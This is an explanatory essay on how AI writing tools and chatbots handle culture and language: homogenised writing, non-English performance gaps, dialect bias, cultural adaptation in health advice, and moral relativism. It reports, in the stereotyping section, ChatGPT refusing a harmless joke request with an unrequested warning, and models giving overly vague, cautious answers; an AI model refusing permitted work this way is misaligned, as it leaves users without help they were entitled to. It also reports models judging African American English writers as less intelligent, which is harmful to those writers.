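In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. They randomly assigned 24 Indians and 29 Americans to write alone, and 36 Indians and 29 Americans to write with suggestions from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model. Everyone wrote four texts in English of at least 50 words each. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Suggestions of up to ten words appeared in grey after the cursor, and participants pressed Tab to accept them.

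To measure similarity, the researchers turned each text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its content, and compared texts on the same topic:

similarity of texts a and b = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Identical texts score 1, and texts with less in common score lower. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text was 0.48 when both writers worked alone and 0.54 when both had suggestions, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations.

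That result alone doesn't show which group's writing moved towards the other's, so the researchers also compared texts when only one group had used AI. AI brought Indian texts closer to the Americans' unaided writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American texts closer to the Indians' unaided writing by 0.12. Texts also became more alike within each country, by about the same amount in both. This suggests that both groups moved towards the model's style, which was already somewhat closer to the American one.

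A second test used a simple classifier to predict a writer's country from the text's embedding. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% on unaided texts to 83.5% on AI-assisted ones. On the emails, where participants weren't asked about food or festivals, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. That is barely better than always predicting "Indian", which would have been right 55% of the time because 36 of the 65 people with suggestions were Indian. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the suggestions did not significantly reduce the Indian participants' grammatical errors.

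The texts about festivals give some idea of what was lost. Writing alone, one participant described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with AI, also mentioned lamps and fireworks, but accepted phrases about "family gatherings and joyous celebrations" that would fit almost any holiday. The model always suggested pizza or sushi as the first food and Christmas as the first festival. There is less evidence that these suggestions changed people's choices. Christmas was the favourite of 3 of the 24 Indians writing alone and 5 of the 36 with suggestions, nearly the same share. None of those writing alone chose sushi, while three of those with suggestions did.

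The statistics overstate the certainty of the results. The similarity tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, though the texts come from only 118 people. The claim that Indians had to modify suggestions more often (in 63.5% of tasks, against 59.4%) is weaker still. Its significance test treats 100 random resamplings of the same data as new observations, and the gap is smaller than the uncertainty they show. But the fall in the classifier's accuracy on emails is large, and because assignment was random, the suggestions are its likely cause.

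### Who gained more time?

The paper's abstract also misleadingly states that AI gave Americans greater efficiency gains. With suggestions, Indians finished a task in 35% less time (180 seconds instead of 278) and Americans in 30% less (161 instead of 232). The two savings did not differ significantly.

The claim rests on a different measure, words per second divided by the number of accepted suggestions. Someone who writes 0.3 words per second and accepts three suggestions scores 0.10, while someone who writes 0.4 and accepts five scores 0.08, despite being faster. Indians accepted more suggestions (25% of those they saw in a typical task, against 19%), so they would tend to score lower even if each suggestion helped them just as much. Agarwal and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by excluding texts with more than seven accepted suggestions, but that doesn't remove it.

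Saving a minute and a half on a short text is useful to people writing in a second language, as most of the Indian participants probably were. Some may also want to sound more American. An Indian consultant writing to a client in Chicago could reasonably choose the style the client expects, but might not want it when describing Diwali.

### Later models and other writers

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment with a newer model. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) reused the experiment's tasks with 149 Indians and Americans, again with GPT-4o. AI supplied 44% of the Indians' text and 18% of the Americans', which confirms that Indians relied on it more. But every participant had AI suggestions, so the study can't test whether AI made their writing more alike.

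Gao and colleagues tested whether people would rely on AI less after seeing a chart of its "values", taken from GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions. AI's share of the text was 24% in the group that saw the chart first, compared with 36% among people who saw no chart, and the texts were less alike. Two other groups answered the survey themselves before seeing a chart. Their reliance was not significantly lower than that of people who saw no chart, and their texts were on average more alike. Showing people such a chart may therefore reduce their reliance on AI, but apparently not reliably.

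*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication with newer models. In the preregistered experiment, 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails to a supervisor in their own language. They wrote the first alone. For the others, they could edit one direct draft and one indirect, apologetic draft, which the researchers had selected from the output of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the direct draft of a request for leave to attend a wedding, the employee tells the supervisor that missing it is "truly not an option for me". In the apologetic draft, the employee asks forgiveness for "this selfish request".

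The researchers counted apologies, polite request forms, hedges and similar markers per 100 words. Without AI, Japanese emails contained significantly more of them than American ones. The direct draft reduced the Japanese participants' count by 3.7, and the apologetic draft raised the Americans' count by 4.9. Drafts in the style typical of the writer's own country changed the count by about half a marker or less. The effect therefore isn't limited to Western models and non-Western users.

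Sakai and colleagues conclude that mismatched drafts are more disruptive, but this follows almost entirely from how much of the draft people kept. On average, between 87% and 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. Suppose someone's own emails have 10 markers per 100 words, and 90% of their final email comes from a draft with 5. That email will have about 5.5. The further the draft is from the writer's style, the bigger the shift. The more striking result is that people added so little of their own wording, even when the draft sounded unlike them.

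The researchers also made the contrast as large as possible by picking the scenarios and drafts that differed most. Prompting the models in Japanese had generally produced more apologetic drafts than prompting them in English, so a Japanese employee who asks for a draft in Japanese would probably see a smaller mismatch. The analysis left out 3 of the 89 Japanese participants and 50 of the 139 Americans because they didn't request both drafts. Some of those Americans explained that they wanted to write in their own words or didn't trust AI with a delicate matter.

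Nobody sent these emails, so the experiment can't show whether a supervisor in Osaka would have taken offence.

### From one email to a whole culture

Sakai and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted emails could gradually change what recipients expect, and so change the norms. This is plausible, but a single-session study can't test it. Studies of online forums seem better suited, since they can follow what people write over several years.

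Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, show how such studies can go wrong. An earlier study by Liu found that conservatives' comments on one Reddit forum became more alike after ChatGPT appeared. It used embeddings that make longer texts look more similar whatever they are about. When Liu and Shu replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of the reported difference between conservatives and liberals remained. When they compared only comments of similar length, the difference was no longer significant. They found a similar false signal in 575,000 answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

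This doesn't undermine Agarwal and colleagues' result. Their four groups wrote texts of similar length during the same period, and Liu and Shu don't rate any single-period study using that type of embedding as at risk. Liu and Shu also reanalysed stories from an earlier randomised experiment and confirmed that stories by writers who received an AI idea were more alike than stories by writers who didn't. Controlled experiments therefore support the claim that writing with AI makes people's texts more alike, but some of the evidence that texts across the internet are becoming more alike is an artefact. Neither forum study compared cultures, so convergence between, say, Indian and American writing remains unmeasured outside the laboratory.

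### How much worse is the service in other languages?

In August 2026, the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* compared the number of speakers of each language with its number of web pages. It concluded that models often lack the accuracy to be useful where people have the least access to information. But it didn't test any models, and page counts are a poor predictor of how well current models perform.

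The gap between languages on exam questions has narrowed a lot. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, gives its models' scores on translated versions of the MMLU exam as a percentage of each model's English score. The table combines scores from this page and an earlier version of it. Haiku models are Anthropic's small, cheap models.

| Language | Haiku 3.5 | Opus 4 | Haiku 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
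|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94.6% | 98.0% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| Hindi | 80.1% | 96.7% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Bengali | 72.9% | 95.2% | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Swahili | 64.7% | 89.5% | 94.0% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 46.1% | 78.9% | 87.0% | 98.5% |

The two pages use different translations of the exam, which could account for small differences in scores but not for an improvement as large as the one in Yoruba. Other developers have reported similar progress. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 71.4% on an easy science test in Hausa, up from 6.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Translation has improved too. *From LLM to NMT* (2024) used text generated by Claude to train a smaller translation program, which matched or beat Google Translate at translating between Yoruba and English.

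The remaining gap depends heavily on which model people use. Suppose a small model scores 85% in English and 87% of that, or about 74%, in Yoruba. Its error rate would rise from 15% in English to 26% in Yoruba. Users who can't afford the best model could therefore face a much larger language gap than that model's score suggests.

The exam is also a favourable test, since it mostly covers school and university subjects, and an easy test can hide gaps in performance between languages. *XLGoBench* (2026), which uses algorithmic tasks of adjustable difficulty, found almost perfect performance in every language on easy tasks. Gaps appeared at intermediate difficulty and were largest in Tamil and Telugu.

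The gap is larger on practical tasks. For *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) at Meta translated a test in which AI agents handle email, calendars and other apps on a simulated phone. Seven agents tried each task three times in English and in ten other languages. Depending on the agent, the share of tasks solved at least once was 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower outside English. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gap, and Claude Opus 4.7 had a gap of 9.1 points.

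Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55% of the gap to the agents, 35% to faulty translation and 10% to the program that judged the results. Some of the most serious mistakes in Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian came from missing articles and plural endings, which led agents to do more than the user had asked. A literal translation may lose the English distinction between "the email" and "the emails". A native speaker would probably have added a number if it mattered, so a test written in Japanese from the start might have produced fewer such errors.

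Users may also find it harder to notice mistakes outside English. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 models on the same questions in English and 13 other languages. Accuracy was on average 3.5 points lower than in English, with drops of 7.3 points in Swahili and 7.8 in Tamil, but the models' confidence generally fell less. A Tamil speaker who relies on a model's stated confidence would trust too many wrong answers.

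All these tests leave out most of the world's languages. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), which tested older models, found that Gemini 2.0 identified the topic of a text about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Results in Wolof, a major language of Senegal, were among the weakest. If Yoruba is the lowest-scoring language a company lists, Wolof speakers can learn little from the list about how well the model works in their language.

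Models' answers vary by language in more than accuracy. Anthropic has found that Claude expresses warmth most in Arabic and Hindi, and rigour most in English and Russian. That might reflect what users in each language ask for. But someone asking in Hindi about a suspicious contract would be worse served if they got sympathy where an English speaker got a careful reading.

### Who uses AI, and in what language

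Use is far more unequal than exam scores. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) reports that ChatGPT received nearly 50 times as many visits per internet user in high-income countries as in low-income ones in May 2025. Language is one possible reason, and the price of mobile data is another. In low-income countries, a five-gigabyte package costs more than 15% of an average person's total budget.

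*AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir et al., 2025) tries to isolate the effect of language on AI use, using Microsoft's estimates for 147 countries and economies. In countries whose main language has little text online, 9.9% of working-age people used AI, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, the paper estimates that language reduced use by 2.1 percentage points, less than a fifth of the raw gap. By that estimate, use in these countries would be about 20% higher without the language barrier (95% confidence interval 4% to 38%). The researchers found no significant change between 2024 and 2025.

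Even this modest estimate is shaky, because the paper assigns each country only one language. It puts Nigeria in the high-resource group because of English, although many Nigerians mainly speak Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo. It puts Indonesia in the low-resource group, although it lists Indonesian as a mid-resource language. The estimate could also include the effects of anything else that discourages AI use and is more common in the low-resource group.

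Some people deal with poor service by switching to English. In Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026), 89.5% of respondents whose primary language wasn't English reported doing this, mostly because they expected better answers. But the survey had only 81 respondents, who volunteered through social media and research networks. Half worked in technology, and most were fluent in English. Cohere also sells multilingual models, so it has an interest in the finding. The survey is evidence that some people switch, but it can't be used to estimate how common switching is, and it provides little information about people who don't know enough English to switch.

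A score for a whole language may miss failures in its dialects. One respondent couldn't get an answer when asking in the Kajkavian dialect of Croatian whether tram eleven was running, while English questions about a Toronto subway line worked even when they used its local nicknames.

### Dialects of a well-served language

Models can serve English speakers poorly too. The best-studied case is African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises early experiments by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, in which models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt mentioned race, but judged speakers negatively when only their dialect suggested it. The contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been trained with human feedback. That training had apparently changed how the models described African Americans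 without changing how they judged speakers of the dialect.

Newer models still judge writers by their dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. Compared with texts in standard American English, all 19 rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated and less employable. Sixteen also rated the writers as less intelligent, though that difference was statistically significant in only 11.

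A dialect gives no information about a speaker's intelligence, so it can't justify a low rating for intelligence. A low rating for professional tone may predict the reactions of many American employers, but a tool that used it to screen applicants would apply that prejudice on the employers' behalf.

Dialect affects what models write as well as how they judge. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six models tested gave a higher probability to continuing a passage of African American English in standard English than in the same dialect. When they had to choose between continuations, most still preferred the standard one, but Gemma 3 picked the dialect 63.4% of the time. Gemma 3's result suggests that developers can reduce this preference for standard English, though always answering in a user's dialect could feel like mockery.

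### When people are wronged as knowers

The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs done to people in their capacity as knowers, and she described two main forms. In testimonial injustice, a listener believes someone less than they deserve because of prejudice about who they are. In hermeneutical injustice, people struggle to understand or explain their own experience because others have kept them from helping to shape their society's shared concepts. Fricker's example is women who struggled to make sense of sexual harassment before they had a name for it.

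Most of the gaps described above aren't epistemic injustices in this sense. If an agent puts a Japanese user's appointment on the wrong day, the user gets worse service, possibly unfairly, but nobody has doubted their word. Fricker originally treated even an unfair distribution of information or education as a different kind of injustice, because it concerns who gets a good, just as an unfair distribution of housing does.

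Worse service becomes testimonial injustice when it lowers the credibility of what someone says. Suppose two tenants send a housing office the same account of a broken boiler, one in standard English and the other in African American English. The office uses a model to rate each complaint's reliability, and the model gives the second tenant a lower score because of the dialect. If the staff act on that score, they believe the tenant less than the evidence warrants. The model may not be capable of prejudice, but it passes on a prejudice from its training, and the office is responsible for relying on the model. The annotation study makes this scenario realistic, although it measured ratings of texts, not staff decisions.

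Hermeneutical injustice is harder to establish. Autocomplete that offers "joyous celebrations" doesn't stop anyone from writing about Laxmi, and the Indian participants already had the words they needed. The injustice would be clearer if people depended on the tool to make themselves understood. For example, a patient might describe an illness as *usog*, a Philippine folk concept, and a hospital's model might replace it with "anxiety" in the summary the doctor reads. The doctor would then have no chance to ask what the patient meant.

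## Adapting to a culture without stereotyping it

A chatbot that ignores a user's culture gives its default answer, which may not fit the user's life. But if it guesses what users want based on their nationality or religion, it will be wrong about those who don't fit the stereotype.

Both errors can occur in diabetes care during Ramadan, when observant Muslims take no food, drink or oral medicines from dawn to sunset. A plan with breakfast at eight and lunch at noon doesn't work for someone who is fasting. But not everyone fasts. Bouchareb, Chrifou and colleagues (2022), in *I am my own doctor*, held focus groups with 73 Muslims with diabetes in the Netherlands, most of Moroccan descent, and 20 of them did not fast. A chatbot that assumed every Muslim patient was fasting would have been wrong about more than a quarter of this group.

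### Ignoring the person, or replacing them with the group

*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models pick up cultural cues. It uses 60 invented patients from six cultures, including Afghan, Māori and Vietnamese. Each patient follows some of the health norms associated with their culture and avoids others. The model sees 18 earlier conversations that reveal these habits, though the patient never names a culture, and then answers health questions taken from real forums.

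GPT-5.2 accommodated only 6.5% of the norms that patients followed, but 51.7% of their wishes to avoid a norm. The second figure is weak evidence of adaptation, because it was 47.3% even when the model saw no earlier conversations. An ordinary answer suits people who avoid a norm because it doesn't mention the norm. The percentages are approximate, since GPT-5.2 also did the scoring and agreed with human annotators only 62% to 64% of the time.

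In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite error, treating individuals as typical of their group. They gave seven models a short profile of each of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents, with facts such as age, education and continent, and compared the models' answers to 55 questions with the respondents' own. The profile slightly raised the correlation between GPT-5.1's answers and those of individuals, from 0.584 to 0.613. But for 80.8% of people, the model's answers were closer to what was typical of their group than their own answers were. If a randomly chosen member of the same group had answered instead of the model, the figure would be about 50%.

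The 80.8% result, which Zhong and colleagues call stereotyping, reflects how little a profile contains more than a flaw in the model. Anyone who knows only six facts about a stranger does best by guessing what is typical, and a perfect guesser would score even higher. When the researchers replaced the profile with a conversation about careers or investments, the figure fell to 32.4%. GPT-5.1's answers had moved away from the group's, but they were no closer to the person's own. Their correlation with people's own answers also fell, to 0.539 and 0.574, which is worse than with no information at all.

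Training models to avoid stereotypes can lead them to ignore culture altogether. Jones (2024), in *Culture machines*, asked ChatGPT to describe New York's birds in the voice of an African American birdwatcher. The response compared the peregrine falcon to Jay-Z and the robin to Aretha Franklin. When Jones asked for a joke featuring such a birdwatcher, ChatGPT warned about stereotypes and instead told one about a bird with a pencil. The refusal implies that any mention of a Black birdwatcher would give offence. Yet race can matter a great deal in birdwatching. In 2020, a white woman in Central Park threatened to call the police on Christian Cooper, a Black birdwatcher.

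Jones also argues that models will always fall back on stereotypes because stereotypes dominate their training text, but two exchanges with an early chatbot can't establish that. The prompt gave ChatGPT little more than a race and a hobby. A description of Cooper's life would have given it better material.

### Four aims that pull against each other

Zhou and colleagues describe this dilemma as a conflict between two of the four aims they find in research on culture and language technology. Researchers want systems to be adaptive, responding differently in different cultural contexts. They also want them to be discerning, avoiding stereotypes and not adapting when users don't want it. Some dialect speakers, for instance, want a program to understand their dialect but not to write in it.

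The other two aims are to be inclusive, by working for many cultures, and nuanced, by knowing each in depth. These also conflict, because a survey can cover dozens of countries but captures little about each, while interviews with local people give detail about one place.

In a review of 57 papers from 2022 to 2024, the weakness researchers admitted most often was covering too few cultures (40%). Only 12% said that their data failed to reflect cultural change, although almost any fixed dataset has that problem. Because these figures count admissions, they reflect what researchers had noticed rather than how common each fault is. Adding countries is the obvious way to widen coverage, since 36% of the papers used nationality as a proxy for culture, but it wouldn't help a model decide whether a particular Moroccan patient is fasting.

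More money can ease the conflict between breadth and depth by paying for interviews in more places. The conflict between adapting and stereotyping comes mostly from a lack of information about the user. If a patient told a chatbot that she was fasting, it could change the meal plan without assuming anything about Moroccans.

To compare the proposed remedies, suppose someone writes to a health chatbot: "I have type 2 diabetes. What should I eat during Ramadan?" The Quran exempts people who are ill from fasting, but in studies that Bouchareb and colleagues cite, 79% to 95% of people with type 2 diabetes fasted for at least 15 days. A safe answer depends on whether this person will fast, what medicines they take and how earlier fasts went.

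### Training on local data

One remedy is to fine-tune a model on examples about particular cultures. In *AlignCultura*, Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested two such models, fine-tuned by other researchers, on a new set of 1,500 English prompts. The better one, CulturePark, made at least one cultural error, such as a stereotype or a misapplied norm, on 36.4% of prompts, compared with 54.9% for Qwen3-8B, an open model without this training. CulturePark also gave fewer answers that were too vague or cautious (12.6% against 20.3%), the fault Jones complained about.

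These gains are hard to interpret. The test compared different systems, not one model before and after cultural training, so other differences may explain part of the gap. Language models wrote the reference answers and scored the responses, and more than half of the prompts were about festivals. Two commercial models without this fine-tuning did at least as well as CulturePark on a combined score for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. CulturePark and Gemini 2.5 Pro both got 49.1, and Claude 3 Opus got 50.3. Both commercial models are now old, so a developer might gain as much by switching to a newer general model.

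It is also unclear how much adaptation the test rewards. In an example from Kashyap and colleagues, a good answer to the question of whether to serve alcohol at all family gatherings is that practices vary and that a respectful approach considers cultural, religious and personal preferences. This answer is reasonable, but it gives a Muslim family in Jakarta and a Catholic family in Bordeaux the same advice.

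A model fine-tuned for the Ramadan question would know about the meals before dawn and at sunset, and about the exemption. General chatbots already know much of this. In March 2026, Alomair, Alsuwayq and colleagues asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot 23 questions about diabetes medicines, in English and Arabic, for *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* (2026). They repeated each question two weeks later. Of the 276 answers, 77% fully followed the international guideline, while 11% contradicted it or gave harmful advice. Harmful or contradictory answers were more common in Arabic (14%) than in English (8%), though the difference could be due to chance. About a third of the answers got a different accuracy score the second time.

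Fine-tuning on the guideline, especially in Arabic, might prevent some of these errors. But every question in that test gave the patient's age, type of diabetes, medicine and dose, which real patients often leave out and fine-tuning can't supply. Fine-tuning teaches a model what is common or official in a group, so the model might tell every Muslim with diabetes that they are exempt from fasting. But many people in the Dutch focus groups knew about the exemption and fasted anyway.

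A model's training also stops, while customs keep changing. *CALM* (2026) criticises this approach because it treats culture as static and may reinforce biases in the data. According to Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025) in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, fine-tuning on survey answers only partly reduces the Western default.

### Building for a named audience

Zhou and colleagues think general cultural competence is still far off and propose localisation as a more practical goal. Software companies have long translated the text in their programs into a fixed list of languages. Cultural localisation similarly requires developers to name the application, its audience and the behaviour they expect. A shopping agent might have to avoid food that breaks religious dietary laws, and an image generator might have to show the local currency.

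Developers who name their audience have to state choices that they would otherwise leave hidden. A website that offers "Spanish" rarely lets users pick a regional variety, so someone else has picked one for them. Developers can also define the audience to suit the task. Zhou and colleagues suggest that, for a health chatbot, medical literacy may matter more than nationality.

A Dutch clinic could build a Ramadan chatbot for its patients of Moroccan and Turkish descent. The chatbot could offer Tamazight, the Berber language that some people in the focus groups spoke better than Moroccan Arabic, and plan meals around dishes the patients cook. *Religious fasting and its impacts on individual, public, and planetary health* explains that the international guideline recommends a health assessment six to eight weeks before Ramadan, so the chatbot could contact patients then. The clinic would learn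 most of this from its patients in advance, so the chatbot would depend less on guesses.

A chatbot localised for a clinic would still have to find out whether each patient was fasting, and it might fail people whom the clinic hadn't expected. Bouchareb and colleagues originally planned to include only people of Moroccan or Turkish descent with type 2 diabetes, but changed their criteria when a few people with other backgrounds or other forms of diabetes wanted to take part. A chatbot built for a fixed audience can't make that kind of change by itself. Localisation is also of little use to the maker of a general chatbot, which has no particular audience, although a company that builds a product on that chatbot can localise the product.

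### Recognising an unfamiliar culture

In *Meta-Cultural Competence*, Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) argue that no collection of cultural data can be complete, because people belong to countless combinations of region, religion, age and occupation. They want models to cope with unfamiliar cultures, and they explain what this would take by adapting Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment about whether a program can learn meaning from text alone.

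A shipwreck separates two pairs of friends, leaving one member of each pair on each of two islands. The friends talk through an undersea telegraph cable, and a clever octopus taps it. The octopus knows nothing about life on land, but it learns how each pair talks. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of the people on one island, and nobody notices. Later, another shipwreck separates a third pair, whose conversations the octopus has never heard, and one of them asks whether their friend is on the other island.

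The octopus could answer no, which would be like refusing to serve a whole group of users. It could imitate the pairs it knows, but the newcomer would find the friend's replies strange. It could reconnect the cable at fixed intervals to listen and learn, which Saha and colleagues compare to fine-tuning on new cultural data. But newcomers don't arrive on a schedule. Saha and colleagues prefer a fourth strategy, in which the octopus notices that the messages don't fit any pattern it knows, keeps the conversation going while it reconnects the cable, and learns the new pattern from a few examples.

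They call this ability "meta-cultural competence" and divide it into two parts. The first, variational awareness, means recognising that the answer to a question differs between cultures, and roughly how much. The second, explication and negotiation, means telling the user what the system has understood about their culture and what it may be missing, then asking as few questions as possible to find out the rest.

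Saha and colleagues measure variational awareness with entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the probability that the model gives to answer i. About two-thirds of countries drive on the right, so a well-informed model should give "right" a probability of about 0.67 when a question about driving names no country, for an entropy of 0.92. The entropy should fall if the question is about Kenya. Suppose a model gives "right" 0.95 when no country is named, and "left" 0.95 for Kenya. Its entropy is 0.29 both times. It answers correctly for Kenya, but it treats the general question as if it had a single answer.

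In a small demonstration, Saha and colleagues put 25 questions to Llama 3.1 8B, first without naming a country and then naming each of five countries. Naming the United States or India made the model less uncertain on 48% of the questions, while naming Iran did so on only 24%. The model is small and dated, and a model that became more confident of a wrong answer would also do well on this measure.

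For the Ramadan question, variational awareness means recognising that people with diabetes differ over whether to fast. The chatbot could say it is assuming a fast from dawn to sunset and invite a correction. It could also help users whom a localised product leaves out. If someone in Ethiopia wrote only "I'm fasting", they might be a Muslim waiting for sunset or an Orthodox Christian avoiding meat and dairy, and the chatbot would have to find out which.

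The octopus has an advantage over a chatbot because it hears the real friend's replies when it reconnects the cable. A chatbot has no access to the answers a good local doctor would have given this patient, so it can learn only from what the patient writes. The octopus also keeps talking to hide its ignorance, which would be dangerous in a system that gives advice about insulin.

*Don't Box Me In* (2026) proposes a system that handles uncertainty about a user's culture by keeping several possible cultural profiles, reweighting them after each message and dropping the unlikely ones. This is better than settling on one label at the start, but the profiles are positions on Hofstede's dimensions, which don't cover personal facts such as whether someone takes insulin.

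A model that recognises a user's culture must also use that knowledge. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) tested this with currencies and units of measurement, which are much simpler than fasting. Models could identify a user's background and recall the local units, but they failed to combine the two when they answered.

### Asking before assuming

Cultural humility, an idea from health care, starts from the fact that patients know their own lives better than professionals do, so professionals ask before assuming and examine their own assumptions. *Co-Designing a Chatbot for Culturally Competent Clinical Communication* (2025) gives instructions for assessing whether clinicians acknowledge their cultural biases and reflect on how their experience shapes their views. A language model has no such experience to reflect on, but it can state what it has assumed.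 Zhou and colleagues suggest humility for health applications, where a wrong guess could stigmatise someone. A recipe app, by contrast, can just offer a local substitute for an ingredient.

A humble chatbot would ask about the patient's plans before suggesting meals, and the wording would matter. "Are you fasting?" could miss patients who eat or drink less without formally fasting. One woman in the focus groups didn't fast but ate less because her family was fasting, and her blood sugar fell too low. An 82-year-old man who was exempt drank only water or tea for most of the day. Some participants also resented it when people outside the family asked whether they were fasting. A better question might be whether the patient expects to eat or take medicines at different times during Ramadan. It would catch both of these cases without making anyone justify a religious decision.

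A chatbot for people with diabetes should probably bring up Ramadan fasting without waiting to be asked. Bouchareb and colleagues cite surveys in which 35% of patients in France and 66% in Turkey had not discussed fasting with a health professional before Ramadan.

However, asking questions is itself a cultural practice. *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes a medical consultation that a model wrote in Hindi without cultural instructions. The model's doctor opened with a long welcome, an invitation to talk freely and some reassurance. Real doctors in India open with short, direct questions, such as "Yes, tell me, what's the trouble?" A patient used to that style might find a series of gentle, open questions evasive.

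Questions can also burden some users more than others. If a chatbot asks about religion only when a user has an Arabic name, it relies on a stereotype and makes that user answer questions before getting help that others get immediately. It would be fairer to ask every user the same question whenever the answer would change the advice.

Asking helps only if the model acts on the answer. When Varadarajan and colleagues told GPT-5.2 which norms each patient followed and which they avoided, it still accommodated only 22.2% of the norms patients followed. The checklist may have been too strict, but the result suggests models need training to use cultural information as well as to collect it.

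Even a chatbot that asks good questions and uses the answers has to decide what to do when a patient intends to fast against medical advice. The international guideline sorts patients by risk and advises those in the highest group not to fast. *Ramadhan fasting for people living with chronic illness* notes that this system rests on expert experience and observational studies and hasn't been tested in controlled trials. The Arab Diabetes Forum's recommendations, *Fasting safely during Ramadan with diabetes*, describe some professional guidance as possibly over-zealous, and point out that research hasn't found more illness or death among people with diabetes during Ramadan than in other months. But a review that Bouchareb and colleagues cite found that the risk of low blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes was 2.6 to 7.5 times as high during Ramadan as in the month before. A high-risk patient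 who is determined to fast may be safer with a careful plan, but a chatbot that provides one may seem to approve of the fast, and knowing more about the patient's culture won't settle whether the chatbot should provide it.

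## Whose norms should a model follow when people disagree?

Suppose a parent writes to a chatbot: "We have found a good husband for our daughter. She is 26 and keeps saying no. Help me persuade her to accept." Even a chatbot that fully understood the family's customs would have to decide what kind of help to give, because the parent and daughter disagree and only the parent is in the conversation.

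A model's assumptions come from particular people and places, but this fact alone doesn't show what the model ought to do. It would take a further argument to show that the model is in no position to judge anyone else's assumptions and so should follow the norms of the user's community.

### From situatedness to deference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes at least three claims that people call "moral relativism". Descriptive relativism is the empirical claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality, and that these disagreements matter much more than any agreement. Metaethical relativism is the claim that a judgement such as "polygamy is wrong" can be true relative to one society's traditions and false relative to another's, but is never true or false absolutely. The third claim is that we have a duty of tolerance, which means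 not interfering when people act on moral judgements we reject, at least when reason can't resolve the disagreement. Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, describes a stricter view, that it is wrong even to judge such people's moral practices.

Someone who starts from situatedness and wants to end at deference needs an extra premise at every step.

| Starting point | Conclusion | Premise needed |
|---|---|---|
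| Models are culturally situated | Societies disagree deeply about morality | The differences concern basic values, not just manners or circumstances |
| Societies disagree deeply about morality | Moral truth is relative to a group | Reason and evidence can't settle these disagreements, and neither side is simply mistaken |
| Moral truth is relative to a group | We should tolerate other groups' practices | A moral principle that limits interference |
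| We should tolerate other groups' practices | A model should follow the local norm | Declining to help is a form of interference, and the group has a single norm |

The premise about basic values is open to dispute. Wong (1998) points out in *Descriptive relativism* that societies may hold different moral beliefs because they apply the same values under different conditions. Two families may both want a daughter to be secure, but only one lives where a single woman can easily rent a flat. Relativists reply that circumstances can't explain every disagreement, and give the moral status of the foetus as an example.

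Most philosophers reject the inference from relativism to tolerance. Metaethical relativists deny that there are universal moral truths, so they can't present tolerance as one. They could say that "people ought to be tolerant" is true relative to some societies, but then it may be false relative to others. The Stanford entry mentions some evidence that people who accept relativism are more tolerant, but this psychological effect doesn't make the inference valid.

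The philosopher David Wong has proposed a premise that would fill the gap. Under his "justification principle", roughly, we shouldn't interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. If a society restricts its press for the good of the community, and free speech has authority only relative to our values, we may have no justification for interfering that its members would have reason to accept. The argument works only for people who already accept the principle, and Wong took the principle from Immanuel Kant, who was not a relativist.

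In later work, Wong argues that any adequate morality must include "accommodation", which means living peacefully with people we disagree with, learning from them and compromising. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this argument rests on Wong's view that all moralities exist partly to help people cooperate.

Metaethical relativism may not even support following the user's norms. In its more common version, people judge by the standards of their own group, so a developer in California could judge the parent's request by Californian standards. Only the less common version uses the standards of the person being judged.

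Tolerance also doesn't require a chatbot to write the letter, since the parent remains free to write one. A chatbot that writes it goes beyond tolerating a norm and helps apply it to the daughter, who has already said no. Wong's principle, applied within the family instead of between societies, would protect her, because the parent would have to be able to justify the pressure to her.

### Wiredu's argument for universals

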